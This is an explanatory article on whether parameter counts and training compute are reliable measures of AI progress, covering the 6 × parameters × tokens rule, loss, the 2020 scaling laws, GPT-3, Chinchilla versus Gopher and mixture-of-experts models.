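# Whether Scale in Parameters and Training Compute Is a Reliable Measure of AI Progress

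## Parameters, training compute and loss

In artificial intelligence, scale is usually measured by a model's parameter count and its training compute. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to set them. Both have grown steeply. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, shows the training compute of leading language models growing fivefold a year since 2020. Companies, journalists and some lawmakers use these numbers as shorthand for how advanced a system is, assuming that a bigger model or training run yields a more capable system.

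### Models, tokens and the two stages of training

A language model is a very large formula that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. Most of the computation is multiplication. The model turns the text into lists of numbers and multiplies those lists by tables of stored numbers, layer after layer. The stored numbers are the parameters. A layer that turns a list of 1,024 numbers into a list of 4,096 needs one parameter for every pairing of an input number with an output number, or about 4.2 million. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to filling in missing figures, goes layer by layer through the 2017 model that introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models since, and reaches a total of about 210 million parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, had 175 billion.

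In a language model, a token is a piece of text, which may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens before the model reads it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, turned 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 tokens per word. The method doesn't require words, so a token can also be an amino acid in a protein or a letter of DNA.

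Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the model reads an enormous body of data and predicts each next token. After every batch, the training program adjusts each parameter in the direction that would have made the right token more probable. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not dependably answer questions or follow instructions. In post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A reasoning model has learned through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining supplies knowledge and post-training lets the model access it.

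Published figures for scale tend to describe pretraining. Epoch AI, for instance, records the compute used for later fine-tuning in a separate column of its database, so a model's main compute figure can leave out training that did much to make the model useful.

### Where the 6 comes from

A short rule gives the training compute of most language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

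Compute is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or one multiplication. Kaplan and colleagues used the rule in 2020, and *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models for Earth-observation data, derives it especially clearly. The rule is easier to understand if you follow one parameter as one token passes through the model.

In the forward pass, the model multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 operations. The training program then compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and works backward through the layers to find what caused the error. This backward pass takes two calculations for the parameter. One finds how the error would change if the incoming number changed, which is used to compute corrections for earlier layers. The other finds how the error would change if the parameter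 changed, which the program uses to adjust it. Each calculation takes a multiplication and an addition, so the backward pass takes 4 operations, for a total of 6.

Take a model with 10 billion parameters that trains on 200 billion tokens:

6 × (10 × 10⁹) × (200 × 10⁹) = 1.2 × 10²² FLOP

Nvidia's V100 chip has a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second. If training reaches 30% of that peak, as Epoch AI assumes in one of its examples, the run would take 1,000 of these chips a little under four days.

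*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, lists a smaller model with 6.7 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Its training compute is 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, the same as in the worked example, although it has a third fewer parameters and 50% more data. A compute figure therefore doesn't show how a developer split the budget between size and data, and the split affects how good the model is.

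In this rule, "tokens" means tokens processed, so a text used twice in training counts twice. "Parameters" means those used on each token. A mixture-of-experts model passes each token through only part of the network, so Epoch AI counts only that part. Similarly, the GPT-3 paper multiplies by 3 instead of 6 for Google's T5 models, because only half of their parameters handle any given token. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) also applies the factor of 6 beyond pretraining, to reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

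The rule omits part of the compute used for attention, the step in which a transformer compares the tokens in view with one another. This compute grows with the length of the text. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) gives fuller counts for two of Meta's Llama 2 models, which are 12% and 13% above the rule's estimates. An error of that size hardly matters when models differ in compute by factors of ten or a hundred. Secrecy matters far more, because outsiders have to guess at both parameters and tokens when a developer publishes neither. Epoch AI places its estimate for GPT-4 in its least certain class, with a 90% range that extends by a factor of 31 in either direction.

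### Loss

Loss measures how badly a model predicts. Look up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm, do the same for every token in the text, and average the results. Here is the calculation for a text of three tokens:

| Token | Probability the model gave it | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Second | 0.25 | 1.39 |
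| Third | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Average (the loss) | | 0.77 |

A lower loss is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. Because of the logarithm, confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. If the model had given the second token a probability of 0.01, that token alone would have contributed 4.6, and the loss would have risen to 1.84.

Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss. In the example it is about 2.15, which means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.15 equally likely tokens. "Log-perplexity" is another name for the loss. For comparison, a model that assigned equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary used by Kaplan and colleagues would have a loss of about 10.8.

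A model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it. An ideal code uses few bits for likely tokens and many for unlikely ones; the three tokens above would take 1 bit, 2 bits and about a third of a bit. Better predictions therefore give a shorter code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, treats prediction and compression as equivalent, regards the training of ever better compressors as the process that drives AI as a whole, and proposes loss as a common measure for comparing developers.

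A loss figure can be interpreted only alongside the text it was measured on. That text has to be new to the model, since a model can score well on familiar text from memory. Kaplan and colleagues held out 660 million tokens for this purpose. Loss also depends on the tokenizer, because it is averaged over tokens. If another tokenizer cut the same three-token text into six tokens, and the model gave the whole text the same probability as before, the loss would fall from 0.77 to 0.38 with no gain in ability. The effect on real models is smaller but not trivial. Taylor and McCoy's *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* compared 19 language models and found that differences in tokenization can shift perplexity by up to 21.6%.

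Loss also does not measure the effects of post-training. Jared Kaplan co-led the 2020 work on scaling laws (formulas that relate loss to size, data and compute) and is now chief science officer at Anthropic. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems.

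### What goes in and what comes out

Parameters, training compute and the amount of data are input measures, which describe what goes into a model. A developer can fix them before training starts, so they are useful for planning a budget or drafting a rule. Loss, benchmark scores and capability indexes are output measures of how the finished model performs, and nobody can be sure of them until the model has been trained and tested.

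A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems. Blind guessing sets a floor on scores, such as 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and once the leading models all score close to 100%, the test can no longer distinguish them. A capability index addresses these limits by combining many benchmarks, easy and hard, into a single score. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

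Capability gains can speed up without any visible change in the growth of training compute. Epoch AI's dashboard shows training compute growing at a single rate, fivefold a year, since 2020. But the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

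It is harder to establish whether ability itself sped up by that much. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, suspects that some of the jump comes from the tests, because new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning arrived at about the same time as the models that were good at those things. Lewis's more basic objection is that test scores can rank ability but can't measure the size of the gaps. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to conclude that the first is 50% better. Lewis extends this objection to every current measure of AI, including loss and the ECI.

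Thermometers once had a similar problem, as *General capability* recounts. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, so scales based on them disagreed until physicists worked out a theory of temperature. AI has no comparable theory of ability yet, so researchers check input measures against test results, and a mismatch may be partly the fault of the tests.

### Three tests of a reliable measure

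A reliable measure of progress would do three jobs:

1. Ranking. Among models released at about the same time, the measure puts the more capable ones ahead.
2. Tracking. The same figure stands for roughly the same ability from one year to the next, so a rise in the number reflects a rise in ability.
3. Carrying over. What the measure indicates in one domain, such as language, it also indicates in another, such as biology.

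Ranking models is the least demanding use of a measure, since only the order has to be right. It is also the use for which compute is most likely to work, because developers working in the same year tend to know the same techniques and use similar data, so compute accounts for much of the difference between their models. Epoch AI finds that benchmark scores follow compute predictably within a single family of models. Across families with different methods and data, the relationship is weaker but still present.

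Training compute can rank models well at a given time and still be a poor measure of progress over several years, because methods change. According to Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developers need around six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. Over three years, that reduces the requirement by a factor of about 216. A model trained with 10²² FLOP could then match an older one trained with 2 × 10²⁴, but ranking them by compute would put the older model far ahead.

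Loss can also fail as a measure for comparing different companies' models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines 13 OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, whose loss the company had measured on one unchanging set of its own code. Because the test is fixed, base models from different years can be compared. They cannot be ranked against a rival's models, because no rival can run its models on OpenAI's private code, and a loss figure from a different text and tokenizer would not be comparable.

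Loss is hard to compare across different kinds of data because its scale depends on the number of possible tokens. DNA has four letters, so guessing evenly among them gives a loss of 1.39. A loss of 1.5 is worse than guessing for a DNA model but far better than guessing for a language model with 50,257 possible tokens. Training compute does not have this problem, since a FLOP is the same operation whether the data are novels or genomes. But equal compute does not imply equal ability. The ability a model gains from 10²² operations depends on what the data contain and on how closely predicting the next token resembles the task people want done, and both can differ greatly between English prose and a protein sequence.

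## GPT-3 and how size became the headline number

The habit of reporting AI progress by size dates largely from 2017 to 2020, when several research teams found that a model's error falls along a smooth curve as the model, its data and its training compute grow. OpenAI built GPT-3 because of that finding, and GPT-3 made parameter count a widely known measure of a model.

### Learning curves and the first compute chart

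In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu measured how much larger datasets improved accuracy on four tasks: translating German into English, predicting text, classifying images and transcribing speech. For each task they took subsets of a training set, each about twice as large as the one before, and searched for the model size that did best on each subset. The work took roughly 50 years of processor time, spread over many graphics chips. In all four tasks the error followed a power law, which means that every doubling of the data cut the error by about the same percentage.

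That percentage depended heavily on the task. Doubling the data lowered the loss in word prediction by about 4%, but it removed about 19% of the errors in image classification. The model's design affected the percentage much less. Two different kinds of network improved at almost the same rate on word prediction, and a better training algorithm lowered the whole curve for character prediction by about 5% but barely changed its slope. A better design therefore gave a one-time improvement, while adding data kept reducing error at a steady rate. Hestness and colleagues expected the curve to flatten at both ends, because a model with very little data can only guess, and one with a great deal is left with errors that no model can remove, such as those caused by mislabelled examples.

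OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) turned attention from data to computing power. It estimated the training compute of well-known systems from AlexNet, an image classifier of 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go. The compute used in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months, or more than elevenfold a year, for a total increase of over 300,000 times. At the pace of Moore's law, the rule of thumb that chips double in power every two years, the increase would have been sevenfold. A companion page, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, lists algorithms, data and compute as three drivers of progress. It explains that OpenAI charted compute because it is "unusually quantifiable", while the other two are difficult to track. That is a fair reason to chart compute, but it doesn't show that compute matters more than algorithms or data.

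Training compute soon stopped doubling every 3.4 months. A later note, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, while the trend implied about ten doublings.

The following year, Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded in *The Bitter Lesson* that 70 years of AI research showed that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He reasoned from the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the computer they have now, so they build in human knowledge to get more out of it. Then a much faster computer arrives, and a simpler method that can use it does better. In Sutton's chess example, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the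 dismay of researchers who had spent years encoding human understanding of the game.

Sutton's essay compares research strategies over decades. It does not show that a model trained with more compute is better than another model trained in the same year. A badly designed model can waste an enormous training run, and compute would then be a poor guide to that model's ability even if Sutton's lesson is correct.

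### The scaling laws of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues gave the idea its formulas. They trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on datasets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and also varied the models' shape. Their parameter counts exclude the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers, because the trends come out cleaner that way. Each formula gives the loss when only one resource is holding the model back:

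loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / parameters)^0.076

loss = (5.4 × 10¹³ / tokens)^0.095

loss = (3.1 × 10⁸ / compute)^0.050

The first formula applies when data is plentiful, and the second when the model is large enough. The third applies when the developer picks the best model size for each compute budget, with compute measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The large constants depend on the tokenizer and have no deeper meaning. The exponents determine how quickly the loss falls.

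Suppose a developer goes from 1 billion parameters to 10 billion, with ample data. The first formula multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, which is 0.84, so the loss falls by about 16%, from 2.38 to 1.99. Perplexity drops from about 11 to about 7. The same arithmetic for all three laws gives:

| Resource | Exponent | Fall in loss from a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
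| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% | about 9,100 times |
| Tokens | 0.095 | 20% | about 1,500 times |
| Compute | 0.050 | 11% | about 1 million times |

These returns diminish steeply, but their regularity impressed people. The compute law held across eight orders of magnitude, and the parameter law across six. Other design choices seemed to matter very little. Kaplan and colleagues found that a wide 6-layer network came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer one with a similar parameter count. If shape hardly matters, the parameter count alone describes a model quite well, which is the best technical reason so far for putting it in a headline.

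The paper also advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model about five times larger and give it only about twice as much data. Kaplan and colleagues had found that larger models learn more from each token, so they reach a given loss on less text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that this advice looks odd at first because the exponent for data is larger than the one for parameters. Researchers at DeepMind corrected the advice two years later.

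"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" acknowledged that it had no theory to explain its laws and so could not establish when to trust them. The laws contradicted one another if extended far enough, because the compute formula predicted a lower loss than the data formula allowed. The two lines crossed at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. The paper also left open whether a lower loss would bring better performance on useful tasks.

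### What GPT-3 showed about size

OpenAI tested that within months by training GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Training it on 300 billion tokens took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which is more than a third of the compute at the crossing point.

OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions, starting at 125 million parameters, which allowed the project to test the effect of size. Each of the eight models processed 300 billion tokens in training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that loss continued to follow the power law over two further orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations. Task scores were less regular. The table gives the percentage of correct answers under few-shot prompting, in which the prompt includes several solved examples.

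| Parameters | TriviaQA (general knowledge) | HellaSwag (choosing the right ending) | Two-digit addition | ANLI, round 1 (logical relation of two sentences) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 7.0 | 33.5 | 2.0 | 32.1 |
| 350 million | 16.3 | 43.1 | 4.1 | 32.5 |
| 760 million | 26.5 | 51.3 | 3.5 | 30.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 32.1 | 54.9 | 4.5 | 32.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 42.3 | 62.9 | 8.9 | 33.5 |
| 6.7 billion | 51.6 | 67.3 | 11.9 | 33.1 |
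| 13 billion | 57.5 | 71.3 | 55.5 | 33.3 |
| 175 billion | 71.2 | 79.3 | 100.0 | 36.8 |

GPT-3's scores on general knowledge and on choosing the right ending rose with each increase in model size. Accuracy on two-digit addition changed little across the six smallest models, then rose from 12% to 56% when the model size roughly doubled. Accuracy on three-digit addition stayed below 10% up to 13 billion parameters and reached 80% at 175 billion. Some of that second jump may be due to the larger gap in size, because the largest model is 13 times the size of the next one, while the other neighbouring models differ by a factor of two or three.

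On ANLI, where guessing is right a third of the time, seven of the eight models did no better than guessing. The full GPT-3 scored 49.4% on WiC, a yes-or-no test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, which is about the same as guessing. No model could reliably restore a word spelled backwards; the best got 0.4% right. Size may not have been the main obstacle on that task, since it requires rearranging letters and the tokenizer splits text into chunks of words.

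One comparison in the paper is evidence against ranking models by size. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best earlier score was 68%, by Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG. The 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 scored 78% with solved examples in the prompt but only 67% without them, so its lead over a model six times larger depended on how the researchers posed the question.

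The experiment also can't separate the effect of parameters on the scores from the effect of compute. Every model processed the same number of tokens, so compute rose in step with parameters, by a factor of about 1,400 from the smallest model to the largest.

Summaries left out most of these details. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), Stanford University's survey of the field, introduced GPT-3 by its parameter count and added that its predecessor, GPT-2, was over 100 times smaller. It also adapted a chart from the GPT-3 paper in which average accuracy over 42 benchmarks rises with model size. OpenAI's researchers had cautioned readers not to treat that average as a "rigorous or meaningful benchmark". The caution was justified because an average can rise smoothly while scores on some of its tests jump and others stay flat.

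*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports on a workshop where researchers discussed GPT-3. They found it remarkable that its new abilities compared with GPT-2 had come merely from a larger model and more data, and several expected much larger models to do better still. The report gives the increase in training data as well as in model size. GPT-2 learned from 40 gigabytes of text and GPT-3 from 570. Headlines that called GPT-3 "100 times larger" left out this fourteenfold increase in data.

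### The parameter race

The race to build larger language models began before GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* traces the record from 100 million parameters in 2018 through 1.5 billion, 8 billion and 11 billion to the 17 billion of Turing-NLG in early 2020. GPT-3 then raised the record tenfold. In October 2021 Microsoft and Nvidia announced Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, and in April 2022 Google presented PaLM, with 540 billion.

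Megatron-Turing and PaLM have almost the same number of parameters, but Megatron-Turing trained on 270 billion tokens and PaLM on 780 billion. The rule of 6 × parameters × tokens gives about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP for Megatron-Turing and 2.5 × 10²⁴ for PaLM, so Google used nearly three times the compute for a model with 2% more parameters.

Sparse models raised parameter counts further. *Switch Transformers*, by Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer at Google, described a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, nine times as many as GPT-3. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so each prediction leaves most of its parameters unused. This is why careful accounts called GPT-3 the largest "dense" or "non-sparse" model. A sparse model needs much less computation per prediction than a dense model with the same number of parameters, but this distinction seldom appears in headlines.

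Even among dense models, parameter count did not always track training compute. The 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 has more than seven times as many parameters as RoBERTa-Large, an earlier model from Facebook. Yet the two took almost the same compute to train, because RoBERTa-Large processed 2 trillion tokens.

### Compute becomes the standard chart

Training compute avoided these difficulties because it counts only the parameters in use and accounts for the amount of training data. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Villalobos and colleagues, 2022) collected compute figures for 123 milestone systems and called compute a "quantifiable proxy" for progress in machine learning. It estimated that compute doubled every 5.7 months between 2012 and 2022, much slower than OpenAI's estimate of every 3.4 months.

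Sevilla later co-founded Epoch AI, whose public database now covers over 3,700 models from 1950 to the present, according to its *AI scaling*. Many compute charts are based on this data. For example, Poleg's *Frontier training compute* plots the highest estimate to date for each month, on a scale where each step up is a factor of ten. Such a chart shows how fast the record rises, but it can't show a decline, because a record never falls, and it leaves out every capable model that needed less compute than the record holder.

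As the charts spread, developers published less of the data behind them. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report gave neither the model's size nor its training compute, citing competition and safety. Other leading developers also stopped publishing sizes for their best models. Most figures for leading models since then are outside estimates, and Poleg warns that those for undisclosed models remain uncertain and open to revision.

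The 31-fold uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 equals about two years of growth in training compute at the current rate. Errors that large often make it impossible to tell which of two rival models used more compute. The long-run trend is much more reliable, because the total growth since 2020 is far larger than the error on any single model.

### The case for scale today

Epoch AI's trend line for training compute, which covers the five models with the most compute at any time, has risen by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020. It doubles every 5.2 months, which is about fivefold growth a year. Developers have achieved this by running more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips. Training costs have grown 3.5 times a year, and chip performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023. Those two rates multiply to a little over five, so higher spending accounts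 for most of the growth in compute.

Epoch AI writes that "the story of AI progress is dominated by scale," and argues that training with more compute, power and data has consistently led to better performance. On its own, a record of compute and ability rising together would be weak evidence, because data and investment also grew and methods improved over the same years. Experiments by Baidu and OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 provide much stronger evidence, because they kept the method fixed and changed only the scale, and error fell along a predictable curve. GPT-3 then extended the curve a hundredfold. Laboratories have no comparable formula for predicting what a year's search for better algorithms will yield, so a company with money to spend can plan around scale more reliably than around new algorithms.

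This is a strong argument for training larger models, but a weaker one for using size to measure progress from year to year, because the experiments held methods fixed.

The growth also depends on a limited supply of chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. As long as the largest training runs grow at twice that rate, they must either last longer or use a bigger share of the world's chips each year. Epoch AI nevertheless expects training compute to keep growing through 2030.

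## Why the smaller Chinchilla beat the larger Gopher

By early 2022 most of the largest language models had trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size, because developers were following the 2020 advice of Kaplan and colleagues to spend extra compute mainly on parameters. DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, was one of these models. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues concluded that Gopher was about four times too large for its compute budget. They then used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, and it beat Gopher on nearly every test.

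### Three ways to find the best size

Training compute is estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, so a developer who doubles a model's parameters on a fixed compute budget has to halve the training data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and analysed them in three ways to find the best split between model size and data.

In the first method, the team trained each model size for four different lengths of time, the longest 16 times the shortest. They could then look up which model had the lowest loss for any amount of compute.

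The second method used nine fixed compute budgets and varied the model size within each. A model that is too small can't make full use of the text, and one that is too large uses up the budget before it has trained on enough text. The loss therefore forms a valley when plotted against model size, and the lowest point marks the best size for that budget.

The third method fitted one formula to the final losses of all the runs.

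| Method | Growth in parameters for 10 times the compute | Growth in tokens for 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lowest loss at each level of compute | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 2. Valleys at fixed budgets | 3.1 times | 3.2 times |
| 3. Fitted formula | 2.9 times | 3.5 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 5.4 times | 1.9 times |

All three methods indicated that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. The team repeated the second method on a different collection of web text and on computer code, and got similar results. The usual rule of thumb from this work is 20 training tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 had fewer than two. By the first method, a model of GPT-3's size needed 3.7 trillion tokens, about 12 times what OpenAI used for GPT-3.

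### The test at full scale

The three methods put the best model size for Gopher's compute budget at 40 to 70 billion parameters. That was a long extrapolation, since Gopher's budget was nearly 200 times the largest one used in the second method. DeepMind tested the estimate by training Chinchilla.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
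| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Training compute, by the rule of 6 | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| HellaSwag (choosing the right ending) | 79.2% | 80.8% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. It also beat Megatron-Turing NLG on LAMBADA and on three of four common-sense tests, although that model is more than seven times larger and took nearly 50% more compute to train.

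The comparison with Gopher was not perfectly controlled. Chinchilla had a better training algorithm, a slightly different tokenizer and, by the rule of 6, about 17% more compute. It was also trained on over four times as much text, which was more likely to include some of the test material. For that reason Hoffmann and colleagues gave less weight to its lower loss on standard texts than to benchmarks such as MMLU. They had only two large models to compare, with nothing in between. But in a smaller experiment, where each model was trained with 10²¹ FLOP, one with 2.8 billion parameters also reached a lower loss than one with 4.7 billion. The smaller model was close to the best size according to their first method, and the larger was the best size according to the 2020 formulas.

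### The Chinchilla formula

The third method's formula splits the loss into three parts:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an ideal model, because nobody can predict every next word of a text. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For the two models they give:

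Gopher: 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.99

Chinchilla: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

Gopher's main problem was too little training data. Its data term is almost five times its parameter term, so more parameters could have lowered its loss only slightly. Chinchilla's smaller size raises the predicted loss by 0.03, but its additional training data lowers it by 0.09. Chinchilla also used 17% more compute, which explains little of the improvement. If DeepMind had used that extra compute to train Gopher on more text, the predicted loss would have fallen by only about 0.01.

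The formula also shows how far Gopher was from the best split. At a fixed budget, a 1% smaller model can be trained on about 1% more text. For Gopher, the smaller size would raise the loss by about 0.0002, and the extra text would lower it by about 0.0007. At the best split, the two effects would cancel out.

By that test, the published constants imply that even Chinchilla was too large. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the constants imply training on about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the other two methods and Chinchilla's design. To find out why, they recovered the data for 240 training runs from the colours and positions of the dots in one of the original charts and refitted the formula.

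They found two mistakes in the Chinchilla paper. The paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The fitting program had also stopped too early because it averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this second mistake, which also explained why the paper's margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

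The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. They give:

Gopher: 1.817 + 0.050 + 0.132 = 2.00

Chinchilla: 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 = 1.97

The corrected fit still predicts that Chinchilla beats Gopher, but by only half as much. It puts the optimal ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter, and Chinchilla passes the 1% test almost exactly. Parameters are also a poor substitute for data under this fit, since a model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would need about 2.2 trillion parameters to match Chinchilla.

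Researchers are still refining the method. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) finds systematic biases in the curves that the second method fits to the valleys. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula. On one set of training runs, it cuts the error in predicting larger models by about two thirds but barely improves the most distant predictions.

### Why the 2020 advice was different

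Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the 2020 study had used the wrong learning rate schedules. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the parameters, and developers usually lower it gradually over a training run. The 2020 study had used one long schedule for every run, including short ones.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* by approximating the 2020 setup and correcting one thing at a time. They analysed over 900 training runs on two collections of web text. The table gives the exponent relating the best model size to compute after each correction. An exponent of 0.5 means that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, and a higher one means that parameters should grow faster than data.

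| Setup | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation of the 2020 study | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the model's last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of their counts. The omission hardly matters for a large model, but the layer accounts for most of the computation in the smallest ones. Small models therefore looked smaller than they were, and the best model size seemed to grow faster with compute than it does.

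Warmup is the opening phase of training, when the learning rate rises from zero. The 2020 study used the same warmup for every model, about 1.6 billion tokens, which was longer than some small models should have trained in total. Those models needed extra text to get through warmup, so data seemed more useful at small scales than it was, and less useful as compute grew. The third cause was the batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates. It was so large that the best small models had only a few hundred updates.

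The learning-rate schedule, which Hoffmann and colleagues suspected of causing the disagreement, made little difference, and the exponent reached 0.50 on RefinedWeb without learning-rate decay. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, independently traced much of the disagreement to how the 2020 study counted parameters at small scale.

All three problems shrink as models grow, so they distorted the results for small models most and skewed the trend line that developers extended to much larger ones. Porian and colleagues note that the 2020 law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. The push for more parameters was therefore based partly on measurement errors in models with well under a billion parameters.

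### Training small models for longer

*Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company that serves millions of users also pays to run the model, and that cost depends on the model's size. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so Chinchilla costs about a quarter as much to run as Gopher.

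That makes it worthwhile to train a smaller model on more data than the rule recommends. By the corrected formula, a model with 35 billion parameters would match Chinchilla's loss after about 3.6 trillion tokens. Training it would take 30% more compute than Chinchilla, but running it would take half as much. The savings would make up for the extra training compute once the model had processed about 2.5 trillion tokens for its users.

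Developers have since trained models on far more tokens per parameter than Chinchilla used. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter* lists 214 tokens per parameter for Meta's Llama 3-70B and 554 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio in models with downloadable weights has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and by August 2025 recent models had about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

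Llama 3-70B has the same 70 billion parameters as Chinchilla, but Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens and used more than ten times the compute.

### Total and active parameters

A mixture-of-experts model contains parallel blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them to process each token. The model has two parameter counts. The total count includes all the experts, while the active count includes only the parameters used for each token. The active count determines most of the computation, but the whole model has to fit in memory, so the total count determines how much hardware a company needs to host it.

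Most large open-weight models of 2025 and 2026 use this design. In the table, the count for Llama 4 Scout comes from Epoch AI's *open weights vs closed weights models*, and the count for Kimi K2 comes from Epoch AI's list of training tokens. The other counts come from Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* for Trinity Large, *Open-Source Speed Demon* for Nemotron 3 Super, and NVIDIA for Qwen3.8-Max.

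| Model | Developer and year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta, 2025 | 109 billion | 17 billion | 16% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI, 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3% |
| Trinity Large | Arcee AI, 2026 | 400 billion | 13 billion | 3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Nvidia, 2026 | 120 billion | 12 billion | 10% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba, 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 4% |

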